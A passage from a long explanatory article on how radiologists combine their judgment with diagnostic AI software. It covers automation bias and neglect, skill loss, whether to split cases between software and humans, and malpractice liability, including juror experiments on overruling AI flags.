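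Rare errors may also be harder to catch. A radiologist who reads 2,000 mammograms a year sees about 16 cancers. If the software misses 10% of them, the radiologist has one or two chances a year to learn where it fails, and may hear about a miss only when the cancer appears much later. Even frequent errors can go unnoticed. Four of the ten readers who answered Alberdi's questionnaire thought ImageChecker had missed the usual proportion of cancers, although it had missed far more.

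The lung pathology study partly tests whether people resist rare errors better than frequent ones, because its program was wrong in only 2.3% of assisted readings. Pathologists who had been right on their own adopted the program's mistake 12 times. They could have been right on their own in at most 39 of the 120 readings with a wrong result, so they gave up a correct diagnosis at least 31% of the time. That is close to the miss rate in Bernstein's experiment. The numbers are small and come from another specialty, but they don't suggest that people resist rare errors better. They also support the FDA's rejection of the claim that users readily notice errors.

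### Loss of skill

The most direct evidence that using AI can weaken unaided performance comes from colonoscopy. In 2025, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues reported on experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced software for spotting growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the software before and after its introduction. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before and 22.4% in the three months after.

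The study was observational, so the patients in the two periods may have differed. The doctors were also busier, because total colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, and tiredness or haste could have lowered detection. Three months is a short time for experienced doctors to lose an established skill. They may instead have paid less attention when the software they had come to expect was missing, which would be easier to reverse.

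None of the radiology experiments described here measured how well radiologists read without software after months of using it regularly. A screening programme could measure this by having radiologists read some mammograms without software at regular intervals and comparing their results with those of colleagues who had never used it. Trainees would need a separate study, since someone who has always read with software may never learn to read without it.

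### Remedies

Radiologists who read the image before seeing the software's output should be able to search it without being influenced, but they can still abandon a correct opinion afterwards. Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology in Milan tested this in 2026 with six radiologists and 200 mammograms. The researchers shifted 30% of the software's ratings by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the wrong rating in 36.1% of cases when they saw it first and in 33.9% when they had already formed an opinion.

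The order of reading therefore made almost no difference. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane still recommends that radiologists read the images before seeing the software's output, as an easy protection against anchoring. Letting the software add a recall but never cancel one, as Second Look's instructions required, would protect patients better, but radiologists could no longer use it to dismiss their own false alarms.

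In the same experiment, both rates fell to about 17–18% when the software showed heatmaps, which colour the parts of the image that most influenced it. But the heatmaps always came in the last of three sessions, so practice with the software and the mammograms may explain some of the improvement. Bernstein's radiologists also missed fewer cancers, 20.7% instead of 33%, in the session where the AI outlined suspicious areas on other X-rays, but that session, too, always came last.

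Other tests of explanations have been less encouraging:

- *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies. Explanations improved performance in five, had no effect in six and worsened it in two.
- *Fool Me Once?* (2024) found that written explanations of chest X-ray results made doctors and medical students rely too heavily on the AI.
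- *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, a 2023 mammography study, found that neither explanations nor attempts to change radiologists' attitudes towards AI did much to stop them following wrong suggestions.

Telling users how accurate a program is does not seem to be enough. Bernstein's radiologists knew that the supposed AI had an AUC above 0.85 and still followed its mistakes. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reported more success with explicit warnings, but its participants classified made-up tissue samples for fictitious diseases, with no medical knowledge to fall back on. Dratsch suggests showing the software's confidence in each result, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram*. That might help with false alarms, but not with cancers the software fails to mark, since they would have no score.

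In training before Alberdi's experiment, the readers saw examples of ImageChecker's false marks, but in the experiment they had difficulty mainly when the software failed to mark a cancer. Practising on cancers that the software had missed would address this more serious error, though none of these experiments tested such training.

Manufacturers could also lower the cut-off so that their programs miss fewer cancers, as Taib's team recommends. But the team warns against adding many prompts, because readers took a median of 34 seconds on mammograms with four or more prompts and 25 seconds on those with none. Paola Clauser, a radiologist in Vienna whom Hall (2026) quotes in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, proposes that hospitals regularly test their software on a separate set of local cases. Radiologists who are used to a reliable program may not notice that it has become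 less accurate after an update to the software or the mammography machine.

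## When radiologists ignore right advice, and whether to divide the cases

Radiologists also miss cancers by rejecting software that is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) took the stored mammograms of 45,602 women from two London screening centres and replaced the second reader with Google's software. They then asked 22 readers to arbitrate where needed. The readers decided against recalling 93 women with cancer whom the software had flagged. The original screening had found only 13 of those cancers. The other 80 came to light before or at the next screening.

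The readers had some good reasons for dismissing the software's flags. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of the 93 cases, and in 36 of those the software had failed to mark the right place. The readers also dismissed 2,307 of the software's 3,124 false recalls. If they had accepted every flag, they would have recalled about 25 more healthy women for each extra cancer found. Rather than simply trust the software more, they needed to know how much weight to give each flag.

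### How far a second opinion should change the first

Suppose a radiologist looks at a chest X-ray and puts the chance of pneumonia at 10%. If that estimate is sound, 100 of every 1,000 such patients have pneumonia and 900 do not, so the odds are 1 to 9. Suppose also that the software flags 90% of people with pneumonia and 10% of people without it, which makes a flag nine times likelier in the sick than in the healthy. To combine the two opinions, the radiologist multiplies the odds by that ratio:

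$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 1$$

Odds of 1 to 1 mean a 50% chance. Counting patients gives the same answer, because the software flags 90 of the 100 sick patients and 90 of the 900 healthy ones.

This works only if the two opinions err independently given the true state. Among healthy patients, in other words, the software must be no likelier to flag those whom the radiologist found slightly suspicious. That is doubtful when both opinions come from the same image. A harmless shadow that worried the radiologist may also trigger the software. The general rule is

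$$\frac{P(D \mid r, s)}{P(\text{no } D \mid r, s)} = \frac{P(D \mid r)}{P(\text{no } D \mid r)} \times \frac{P(s \mid D, r)}{P(s \mid \text{no } D, r)}$$

where *D* is the disease, *r* is what the radiologist has seen and *s* is the software's result. The last fraction asks how much likelier the result is in the sick than in the healthy among patients who already look this way to the radiologist. The more the evidence overlaps, the closer that fraction comes to 1 and the less the radiologist should move.

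| Overlap between the two opinions | Sick patients flagged (of 100) | Healthy patients flagged (of 900) | Correct chance of disease after a flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| Partial | 90 | 270 | 25% |
| Complete | 90 | 810 | 10% |

Overlap can even change whether the radiologist should raise or lower their estimate. Suppose 5% of patients have a disease and the software gives one patient a 20% chance. Taken alone, that score is evidence of disease. But if the radiologist has already seen a dense shadow and thinks the chance is 50%, and the software usually gives much higher scores when such a shadow really is disease, then a score of 20% is evidence against it. A radiologist who treated the score as independent evidence would raise their estimate to 83% when they should lower it.

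### An experiment with 227 radiologists

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested how well radiologists do this. They first circulated the study in July 2023, and the latest version dates from August 2026. In the study, 227 radiologists read chest X-rays from a set of 324 Stanford patients. The software, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 chest X-rays and estimates the probability of each of several findings from the image alone.

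Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the patient's clinical history, with the software's probabilities, and with both. Most (159) read 15 different patients in each condition. Another 33 read the same 60 patients in all four, with at least two weeks between repeat readings, and 35 read 50 patients without the software and then with it. The repeat readings in these last two groups showed how a radiologist's opinion of the same patient changed. The reference standard was whether the average probability given by five experienced chest specialists exceeded 50%.

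The software alone had an AUC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. A statistical formula that combined its probabilities with the radiologists' reached 0.88, so the two sets of probabilities contained different information. Yet seeing the software's output did not make radiologists more accurate on average, although their probabilities moved about 18% closer to the software's and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their error by 4%.

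The flat average concealed gains and losses. Radiologists improved when the software was nearly sure that a finding was absent, and got worse when it gave a middling probability. To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted an equation to the readings:

$$\log(\text{final odds}) = b \times \log(\text{software's ratio}) + d \times \log(\text{radiologist's own odds})$$

A radiologist who combined the evidence correctly would have *b* = *d* = 1 and would adjust the software's ratio for overlap. The best-fitting version had *b* = 0.26 and *d* = 0.88, with no adjustment for overlap. Radiologists therefore gave the software's evidence about a quarter of its proper weight, which the researchers call automation neglect, and treated that evidence as independent of what they had seen themselves.

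With these weights, the radiologist in the pneumonia example would end up at about 20%, however much the software's opinion overlaps with their own. That is far too low if the opinions are independent, about right if they partly overlap, and too high if the software only repeats what the radiologist already knew. So the same person can neglect good advice and still follow bad advice, which helps reconcile this experiment with those on automation bias.

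The evidence for the second error is fairly direct. In 22.5% of the readings, treating the software as independent would push the radiologist the wrong way, and accuracy did fall in those readings. If the radiologists' only error had been to give the software too little weight, their accuracy would have improved less than it should have, but it would not have fallen.

The result is a less certain guide to current products. CheXpert dates from 2019 and did not mark the location of suspected problems. The radiologists studied 50 example cases beforehand but did not have months of practice with the software, and the reference standard was expert opinion rather than a biopsy. Therapixel's reader study tested a newer program on a different task, mammography, and found a clear gain. But *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis, found no significant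 improvement with assistance for either junior or senior radiologists. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people gave AI recommendations too little weight when revising their beliefs.

### Who gains from the software

If some radiologists combine evidence well, a hospital could give the software only to them. Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for such radiologists among 140 participants in the same experiment. They measured each radiologist's average error across 15 findings on a scale of 0 to 100. Unaided errors ranged from about 6 to 14 points, and the software's effect ranged from a 1.4-point reduction in error to a 1.3-point increase. Some of the spread in effects was due to chance. After a correction for this, the software reduced average error by 0.47 points for the half of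 radiologists it helped most and increased it by 0.36 points for the other half.

Radiologists' years of experience, specialism in chest imaging and familiarity with AI tools did not predict whether they would gain from AI assistance. This is consistent with the finding that novices follow wrong advice more readily. In the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues, the least experienced readers also gained the most from correct marks, and this benefit can cancel out the harm from wrong advice.

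Unaided skill was no better as a predictor of benefit. Weak readers will seem to benefit most if researchers use the first reading to measure both skill and improvement, because a radiologist who has bad luck on a set of cases will probably do better on a second reading, with or without software. When Yu and colleagues measured skill on some patients and benefit on others, the apparent relationship disappeared.

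The software's accuracy mattered much more. When its probability was within 20 points of the truth, radiologists' error fell by 0.7 points. When it was off by more than 80 points, which was rare, their error rose by 17 points. One hint that personal qualities matter comes from *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), which, according to Agarwal and colleagues, found larger gains among radiologists who judged their own accuracy well. That makes sense, because radiologists need to know how good their own judgment is to weigh it against the software's.

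Radiologists' willingness to accept AI results also changes with use. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists in one hospital system as it introduced software to detect pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. Across more than 100,000 scans, radiologists rejected 30% of the software's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some still rejected half, while others accepted nearly all.

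The radiologists may have learned when the software was right, or they may have stopped checking. The study found no change in patients' mortality, but mortality is too crude a measure to detect a modest number of missed clots or unnecessary treatments.

### One judge for each case

If radiologists become less accurate when they combine their own judgment with the software's output, a hospital could divide the cases instead. It could let the software alone decide the cases it classifies accurately and send the rest to radiologists who never see its output.

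For each software score, Agarwal and colleagues worked out whether the software, a radiologist, or a radiologist with the software's help should decide the case. They chose the option with the lowest total cost, *mV* + *C*, where *V* is the expected harm from errors, counted in missed findings, *m* is the dollar cost of one missed finding, and *C* is the cost of the reading, set at $10 for a radiologist and zero for the software. For airspace opacity, an abnormal whiteness in the lungs, the software should decide nearly all cases if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should take up to about half of the cases, most of them without the software's help.

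The result depends on radiologists making the two errors. If they combined evidence correctly, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the software, so better training could undo the argument for dividing the cases. Alternatively, the radiologist could record a probability before seeing the software's, and a computer could merge the two with a formula like the one that reached an AUC of 0.88. But this would save no reading time, and Agarwal and colleagues warn that radiologists might change the numbers they report once they knew how a machine would use them.

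Pranav Rajpurkar, who worked on both chest X-ray studies, and Eric Topol of Scripps Research proposed separate roles for AI and radiologists in a 2025 editorial. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* quotes Rajpurkar saying that radiologists "don't know when to trust AI and when to trust themselves". The editorial allows some cases to go to both AI and a radiologist. Two of its three models divide the tasks within a case rather than the cases themselves, for example by having software gather the patient's history before the radiologist reads the image.

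An earlier study, *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022), simulated such a division in mammography. Vara's software cleared mammograms that scored below one cut-off and flagged those that scored above a higher one. The rest went to a radiologist without the software's opinion. The study tested this on 2,793 cancers and 80,058 normal mammograms from two German sites that had supplied no training images.

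| Arrangement | Mammograms correctly cleared by software | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | None | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Software alone | 91.3% | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Divided, main setting | 63.0% | 89.8% | 94.3% |
| Divided, software clears more and flags less | 73.8% | 86.8% | 95.9% |
| Divided, software clears less and flags more | 44.5% | 93.3% | 91.0% |

The software alone did worse than a radiologist on both measures, but the main divided setting did better than the radiologist on both. Many of the software's mistakes were on mammograms with middling scores, which the divided setting sent to a radiologist. The software's AUC was 0.951 on all the mammograms and 0.982 on those that were not sent on.

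Vara funded the study, and four of its six authors were affiliated with the company. The simulation also assumed that radiologists would accept every confident AI verdict, right or wrong. In PRAIM, which later used a similar safety net in real screening, radiologists kept their original decision after about half of the alerts. The test included only cancers that double reading had found, so it cannot show what would happen to interval cancers.

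A Dutch team led by Verboom used the software's result alone only when its certainty was high, and had two radiologists read every other case. AuntMinnie's *Hybrid AI reading shows success in breast cancer screening* reports a test on 41,469 stored mammograms, including 34 from women who later had interval cancers. According to *AI-Guided Hybrid Reading Maintains Mammography Accuracy*, the radiologists read 61.9% of the examinations, and cancer detection and recalls stayed close to those of ordinary double reading. The saving was smaller than in the German simulation, but the baseline here was two radiologists instead of one.

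Allegretto's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* describes the strongest test so far, a prospective Spanish study of 31,301 women. Transpara cleared low-risk mammograms by itself, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. According to the study's abstract, reproduced by the Institut national du cancer, workload was 63.6% lower than with ordinary double reading, and detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women. But recalls rose by 14.8%, and the new method failed the study's test of whether it was no worse than double reading on recalls.

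The Spanish study left low-risk mammograms unread and gave radiologists the software's help on the others. Leaving mammograms unread cannot find extra cancers, so the gain must have come from that help. The study supports leaving low-risk mammograms unread, as Vara's autonomous certificate allows, but not having radiologists read the rest without the software. MASAI also used scores to sort mammograms and let radiologists see the scores.

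### Objections to dividing the cases

A program can do well on average and still fail on a rare disease. If it missed every cancer of a type that makes up 1% of the total, its sensitivity would fall by only one percentage point, less than the 2.6-point gain in the German simulation. Leibig and colleagues found no significant loss in any group they examined, but those groups were broad, such as small tumours or dense breasts. In Warren and colleagues' sample of about 45,000, 25 of the 29 patient groups each had fewer than 300 women with cancer. A program could also fail on images from a particular X-ray machine if its training set included few of them. Siemens images made up only 0.9% of the Google program's training set, and the study arm that used the program did worse on them than two humans, although with just 35 cancers this could be chance.

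A chest X-ray can show many diseases, but Agarwal and colleagues considered one finding at a time. Suppose software looks for ten findings and gives a confident result for each of them in 90% of patients. If uncertain results for different findings are unrelated, it will give confident results for all ten in only 35% of patients, and a radiologist will have to open the images of the other 65%. An abnormality outside the ten would go unseen in the images that nobody opened.

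Software can also get worse without anyone noticing. Warren and colleagues cite a case in which an X-ray manufacturer's software upgrade changed an AI program's performance. If an upgrade lowered every score slightly, some cancers would fall below the lower cut-off and no radiologist would see them. A programme could test the software after each upgrade without letting it affect care, as *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* did, but it would lose the labour saving during the test.

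Performance also differs between sites from the start. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review of studies published between 2015 and 2025, reports an average AUC of about 0.89 for software alone, but estimates that the AUC in a new setting could be anywhere from 0.73 to 0.96. It concludes that the evidence supports using software as a second reader after local testing, but not as a replacement for the radiologist.

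Dividing the cases removes a human check that is often useful. The arbitration readers in London rejected nearly three-quarters of the software's false recalls. They could compare a mammogram with earlier ones, which the software did not analyse, and said that this had changed their decision in 60% of the cases where earlier images existed. The gain from clinical history in the chest X-ray experiment also suggests that a human check is useful. Confident positive results therefore seem a poor choice for full automation. A screening programme recalls so few women that reviewing each of those results would take a radiologist little time. Letting the software clear normal mammograms saves far more work, but mistakes there are the hardest to discover.

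The whole arrangement depends on the software knowing when it is likely to be wrong. Verboom told The ASCO Post's *Hybrid AI Approach With Uncertainty Quantification for Mammography Reading* that building a measure of certainty into the software mattered more than the particular way her team had split the work. One measure they used, according to Healthcare in Europe, was the entropy of the software's probability of cancer, *p*, for the most suspicious region:

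$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

Entropy is 1 when *p* is 50% and close to 0 when *p* is near 0% or 100%, so it identifies cases in which the software's output is uncertain. But if the software sets *p* at 2% for an unfamiliar kind of tumour, the entropy is 0.14 and the case counts as certain.

A programme can find out how often this happens only by following the women whom the software clears. Even if none of them had a missed cancer, it would need to follow about 10,000 to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 3 in 10,000. It would need that many again for each group of women, or type of machine, for which it wanted the same assurance. Verboom expects some women will eventually go home without a radiologist having seen their mammograms, but told RSNA, "We're not there yet".

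## The radiologist's liability for a missed or false finding

A patient harmed by a mistake in a radiology report can sue the radiologist who signed it, whatever the software showed. Researchers who study how such a lawsuit might go have mostly used one hypothetical case. A 50-year-old arrives at an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The drug t-PA may dissolve a clot if that is the cause, but it worsens bleeding in the brain, so the treating doctor orders a CT scan first. The radiologist reports no bleeding, and the doctor gives the drug. The patient did have a bleed and suffers permanent brain damage.

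### What the patient must prove

The claim would be for negligence, which has four elements. The radiologist must have owed the patient a duty of care, as anyone who interprets a patient's scan does, and must have breached it by falling below the standard of care, which is what a reasonably competent radiologist would have done. The breach must have caused an injury, and the injury must amount to real harm. Causation is fairly simple here, because the doctor would not have given t-PA to a patient with a known bleed.

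Causation is harder to prove when a cancer is diagnosed late. Suppose the patient's chance of a cure was 40% when the radiologist missed the tumour and 20% when another doctor found it. Under the traditional test the claim fails, because the patient would probably not have been cured even with a prompt diagnosis. Many US states let patients claim for the lost chance instead.

The main dispute is usually over breach, since competent radiologists also miss findings. Carey's *Radiologists navigate perilous malpractice trends* describes a Pennsylvania case in which a radiologist missed a cancerous lesion in the chest wall on a scan ordered for jaw pain. The lesion went undetected for two years, and the patient died. The jury found for the radiologist, and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

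Other juries may be less forgiving. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin, who wrote that once jurors can see an abnormality for themselves, it is hard to convince them that a trained specialist should be excused for missing it. If software flagged the scan at the time, the patient's lawyer can also argue that the radiologist was warned.

### Following or overruling the software

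| What the software did | What the radiologist did | Result | Likely dispute about breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged a real bleed | Agreed | Bleed reported | None |
| Flagged a real bleed | Overruled the flag | Bleed missed | Could a competent radiologist have dismissed the flag after checking? |
| Missed a real bleed | Agreed | Bleed missed | Would a competent radiologist have seen the bleed unaided? |
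| Missed a real bleed | Reported it anyway | Bleed reported | None |
| Flagged a healthy scan | Agreed | t-PA wrongly withheld | Did the scan itself give any reason to report a bleed? |
| Flagged a healthy scan | Overruled the flag | Scan correctly cleared | None |

Blaming the software is a weak defence in the third and fifth rows, because the FDA's definitions leave the final judgement to the clinician. Under the label for triage software, an unflagged scan still needs a full reading. A radiologist who skimmed the scan because no flag appeared would have ignored the product's instructions, and the patient's lawyer could point this out in court.

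Doctors seem to expect this. In *It's still 100% on me* (2026), an interview study about a tool that recommends drugs, one physician had testified in a malpractice case in which a doctor consulted a colleague and then departed from professional guidelines. The interviewed physician thought that departing from guidelines on software's advice would carry the same legal risk.

### How custom can protect a doctor who ignores good advice

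*Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) presents a treatment case, where the standard of care is easier to state. Software recommends a chemotherapy dose for a woman with ovarian cancer. The dose may be standard or unusual, it may be right or wrong for her, and the doctor may accept or reject the advice. The patient is harmed in four of the eight possible combinations.

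Under existing law, the doctor would probably be liable in the two harmful cases where the patient got the unusual dose, and probably not in the two where she got the standard one, whatever the software advised. A doctor is therefore fairly safe from liability after rejecting correct advice to use an unusual dose, even though the patient suffers, but not after accepting wrong advice to use one. As MedTech Dive reported, this gives doctors a reason to use AI only to confirm what they had already decided, which loses the benefit of the advice whenever it is better than ordinary practice.

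Something similar could happen in radiology when software recommends unusual follow-up. Guidelines generally advise against routine follow-up of very small lung nodules in people at low risk of cancer. If software rates such a nodule as probably malignant, a radiologist who leaves it alone has followed accepted practice, even if the nodule turns out to be cancer. A radiologist who follows the software and recommends a biopsy has less protection if the needle punctures the lung. Accepted practice protects radiologists much less in the brain-bleed case, because it does not tell them to report a scan with a visible bleed as normal.

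### When not using software could be negligent

If most radiologists used a program for a particular task, working without it could fall below the standard of care. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* (2026) describes two liability risks for doctors, relying on wrong advice and failing to use an accurate tool that was available.

A court can find a doctor negligent even if the doctor followed customary practice. Courts in some US jurisdictions now judge doctors by what a reasonable doctor would do rather than by what doctors customarily do. In 1974 the Supreme Court of Washington State held eye specialists negligent for not giving a cheap, harmless glaucoma test to a patient under 40, although eye specialists did not routinely test patients that young. In England, a doctor who follows a practice that a responsible body of colleagues accepts is usually not negligent,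 but a court can reject a practice that has no logical basis.

A detection tool's popularity is poor evidence that it helps radiologists. By 2008, American radiologists were using the first detection software on about three-quarters of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, and a lawyer could have argued then that a radiologist who read without it was not keeping up with the profession. But the large studies found that the software did not help radiologists find more cancers in ordinary practice.

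The patient would also have to prove that the software would have changed the outcome. Suppose a program catches 80% of bleeds of the kind that the radiologist missed, and radiologists accept 60% of its correct flags. The chance that it would have prevented the miss is

$$0.8 \times 0.6 = 0.48$$

This is just short of the "more likely than not" that the traditional test requires. But the patient's lawyer could run the program on the stored scan. If it flagged the bleed, the first figure would rise to 1 and the chance to 60%. The court would then have to check that the lawyer had used the version on sale at the time, since a later one might catch bleeds that the earlier one missed.

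A claim against a radiologist for not using AI looks weak for most American mammography today, because no randomised trial has compared single reading by American radiologists with and without modern software. The claim would be stronger if the radiologist had switched off a program that the hospital had installed for every scan. If the hospital never bought the software, the patient's complaint would be mainly about the hospital.

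### Jurors and unusual advice

American juries usually decide whether a doctor was negligent, so the predictions of Price and colleagues depend partly on whether ordinary people judge these cases as lawyers do. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) presented the chemotherapy case to a sample of American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 responses. Each participant read one version of the case, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

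In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. The doctors' responses matter because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts.

| Software's advice and doctor's decision | Americans, 2020 | Americans, 2023 | German doctors, 2023–2024 |
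|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, accepted | 5.77 | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Unusual dose, accepted | 5.09 | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Unusual dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 5.31 |

In 2020, participants rated the doctor who accepted the software's advice to give an unusual dose above the one who rejected it, and in the later samples the two ratings were close. Had they judged only by custom, they would have rated the doctor who rejected the unusual dose well above the other. The doctor who rejected advice to give the standard dose got the lowest rating each time. Participants apparently gave doctors credit both for following custom and for following the software.

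Tacconelli and colleagues conclude that malpractice law need not discourage doctors from using AI. This is reasonable for the American sample, where accepting unusual advice was at most slightly better or worse than rejecting it. The German doctors' ratings are less precise and may have been noticeably more favourable to accepting. Among Americans, the penalty for rejecting standard advice also shrank from 1.90 points in 2020 to 0.71 in 2023, so attitudes may still be changing.

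### Jurors and a missed bleed

A radiologist who overrules an AI flag makes a factual judgment, and by the time of a trial everyone knows whether it was right. Michael Bernstein's team at Brown University examined how jurors react to such cases in a 2025 study for *NEJM AI*. In the study, 1,334 American adults judged a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a lung cancer that later killed the patient.

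The researchers randomly assigned participants to five versions. In one, the radiologist had no software. In two, the software had also missed the abnormality, and in the other two, the software had caught it. One version in each pair also told participants how often the software was wrong.

The team's second juror study, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the order and number of readings mattered. The researchers randomly assigned 282 people to one of two versions of the brain-bleed case. In both, the software correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist overruled it. The radiologist read the scan once in one version, after seeing the flag, and twice in the other, before and after seeing it.

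| What participants read about the brain bleed | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| No software (2025) | 56% |
| Software also missed it (2025) | 50% |
| Software also missed it, error rate disclosed (2025) | about 33% |
| Software caught it (2025) | 72.9% |
| Software caught it, radiologist read once (2026) | 74.7% |
| Software caught it, radiologist read before and after the flag (2026) | 52.9% |

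*Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) and *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) report the 2025 figures. In the lung cancer case, 78.7% sided with the patient's family when the software had caught the tumour.

Bernstein calls the higher figure an "AI penalty" and suspects that people think of AI as magic. But part of the penalty may be fair, because a radiologist who misses a bleed after a warning had a better chance to find it than one who wasn't warned.

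Participants were less likely to blame the radiologist when they knew the software's error rate. As in the earlier pneumonia example, half of a fairly accurate program's flags can be wrong, and a radiologist who accepted them all could keep t-PA from patients who needed it. A juror who heard only about one correct flag would not know this. Still, an error rate cannot show whether this particular bleed was easy to see.

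Disclosure also helped the radiologists who had agreed with the software, which Bernstein's explanation does not account for. Perhaps participants who learned that the software rarely missed a bleed concluded that this one was unusually hard to find.

The second reading lowered the share of participants siding with the patient by 22 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 11 points. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) gives the counts as 106 of 142 participants for a single reading and 74 of 140 for a double reading, but its opening summary reverses the result. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the machine, but that description fits poorly because the radiologist had rejected the machine's warning.

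The experiment cannot show why the second reading helped. Participants may have valued an opinion formed without the software, or just the extra look. A version in which the radiologist read twice after the flag would distinguish between these explanations.

### From a written case to a courtroom

Participants in all these experiments read a short description of a case. They saw no scan, heard no opposing experts and did not discuss the case with anyone. At a trial, a defence expert might explain why the bleed was hard to see, and the patient's expert might circle it on a screen.

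Deliberation could enlarge the differences. If 12 jurors were drawn at random from people like those in the 2025 study, at least seven would initially favour the patient in about 56% of juries when the radiologist had no software, and in about 92% when the software had detected the bleed. Discussion might then strengthen that majority or change its members' minds.

The experiments also start from a patient who has already come to harm. As Tobia and colleagues point out, a doctor's overall risk has two parts:

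$$\text{risk} = P(\text{harm}) \times P(\text{liability} \mid \text{harm})$$

Suppose a radiologist misses 10 bleeds without software and six with it, including two that the software flagged and the radiologist overruled. If every miss led to a claim, and claims succeeded at the rates in the 2025 study, the radiologist would lose 5.6 claims without software and about 3.5 with it. The radiologist's total risk can therefore fall even if jurors are harsher about each overruled flag.

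### Few court decisions

By early December 2026, no widely reported judgment or settlement had depended on whether a radiologist followed or overruled software. Experts told Bettelheim there were few established precedents. The Pennsylvania case shows that missing a finding is not always negligent, but Carey's account of it does not mention software.

Disputes may exist despite the shortage of decisions. Most malpractice cases settle outside the public record, and those that reach court can take years, according to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. Berlin found that lawsuits had followed new imaging methods more and more quickly. The first lawsuits came more than 10 years after the introduction of ultrasound, eight years after CT and four years after MRI.

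### Defensive practice

A radiologist who doubts an AI flag can order another scan. The patient bears the worry and discomfort, and the patient or an insurer pays. If the radiologist dismisses the flag and is wrong, the patient may sue. Most of the Chicago-area radiology lawsuits that Berlin studied were about missed diagnoses, so a radiologist has more to fear from a missed finding than from a false one. Grayson Baird, who worked on both of Bernstein's juror studies, said these pressures discourage radiologists from disagreeing with AI. Two radiologists in the aneurysm experiment by Kim and colleagues had said much the same about their own decisions.

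Reading twice might reduce the legal risk without an extra scan, but it takes time, and it helps the radiologist in court only if someone can prove that the first reading took place.

Greater liability could lead doctors to use AI less or more. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which doctors use AI too little when liability is moderate, because they worry about being blamed. When liability is high, they may use it too much, because the developer has invested more in accuracy. The model does not establish whether this happens in hospitals.

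### Keeping the software's output

*Radiologist burnout* reports that some hospitals permanently store the software's findings with the images. A patient's lawyer could use a stored flag to show that the radiologist had a warning. In US lawsuits, each side can generally demand relevant records from the other, and a hospital that deletes them once it expects a claim risks a court penalty.

In *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), one physician worried about how documenting the acceptance or rejection of AI advice might affect liability. Such concerns may also influence care. In Bernstein's chest X-ray experiment, radiologists ordered slightly more unnecessary follow-up when they believed that the AI result would stay in the file.

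Deleting the software's output would not reliably protect the radiologist, since the patient's lawyer could run the software again on the stored scan. It would also destroy evidence that might help the defence. A useful record would include the software's version and cut-off, what it displayed and when, and the radiologist's opinion before and after seeing it. The radiologist could then prove that an unaided reading came first, or that the software had shown nothing. A short note on why the radiologist rejected a flag would also let a court judge the reasoning without relying on years-old memories.

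### Proposals to protect doctors

In October 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) published a framework that divides responsibility for harm from clinical AI among doctors, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). In November it called for federal and state laws to shield clinicians when AI products harm patients. According to Bettelheim, the AMA also wants AI companies to carry adequate insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

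The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from such a shield. Radiologists are divided about who should be responsible. In a European Society of Radiology survey that *Radiologist burnout* cites, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for harm involving AI, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

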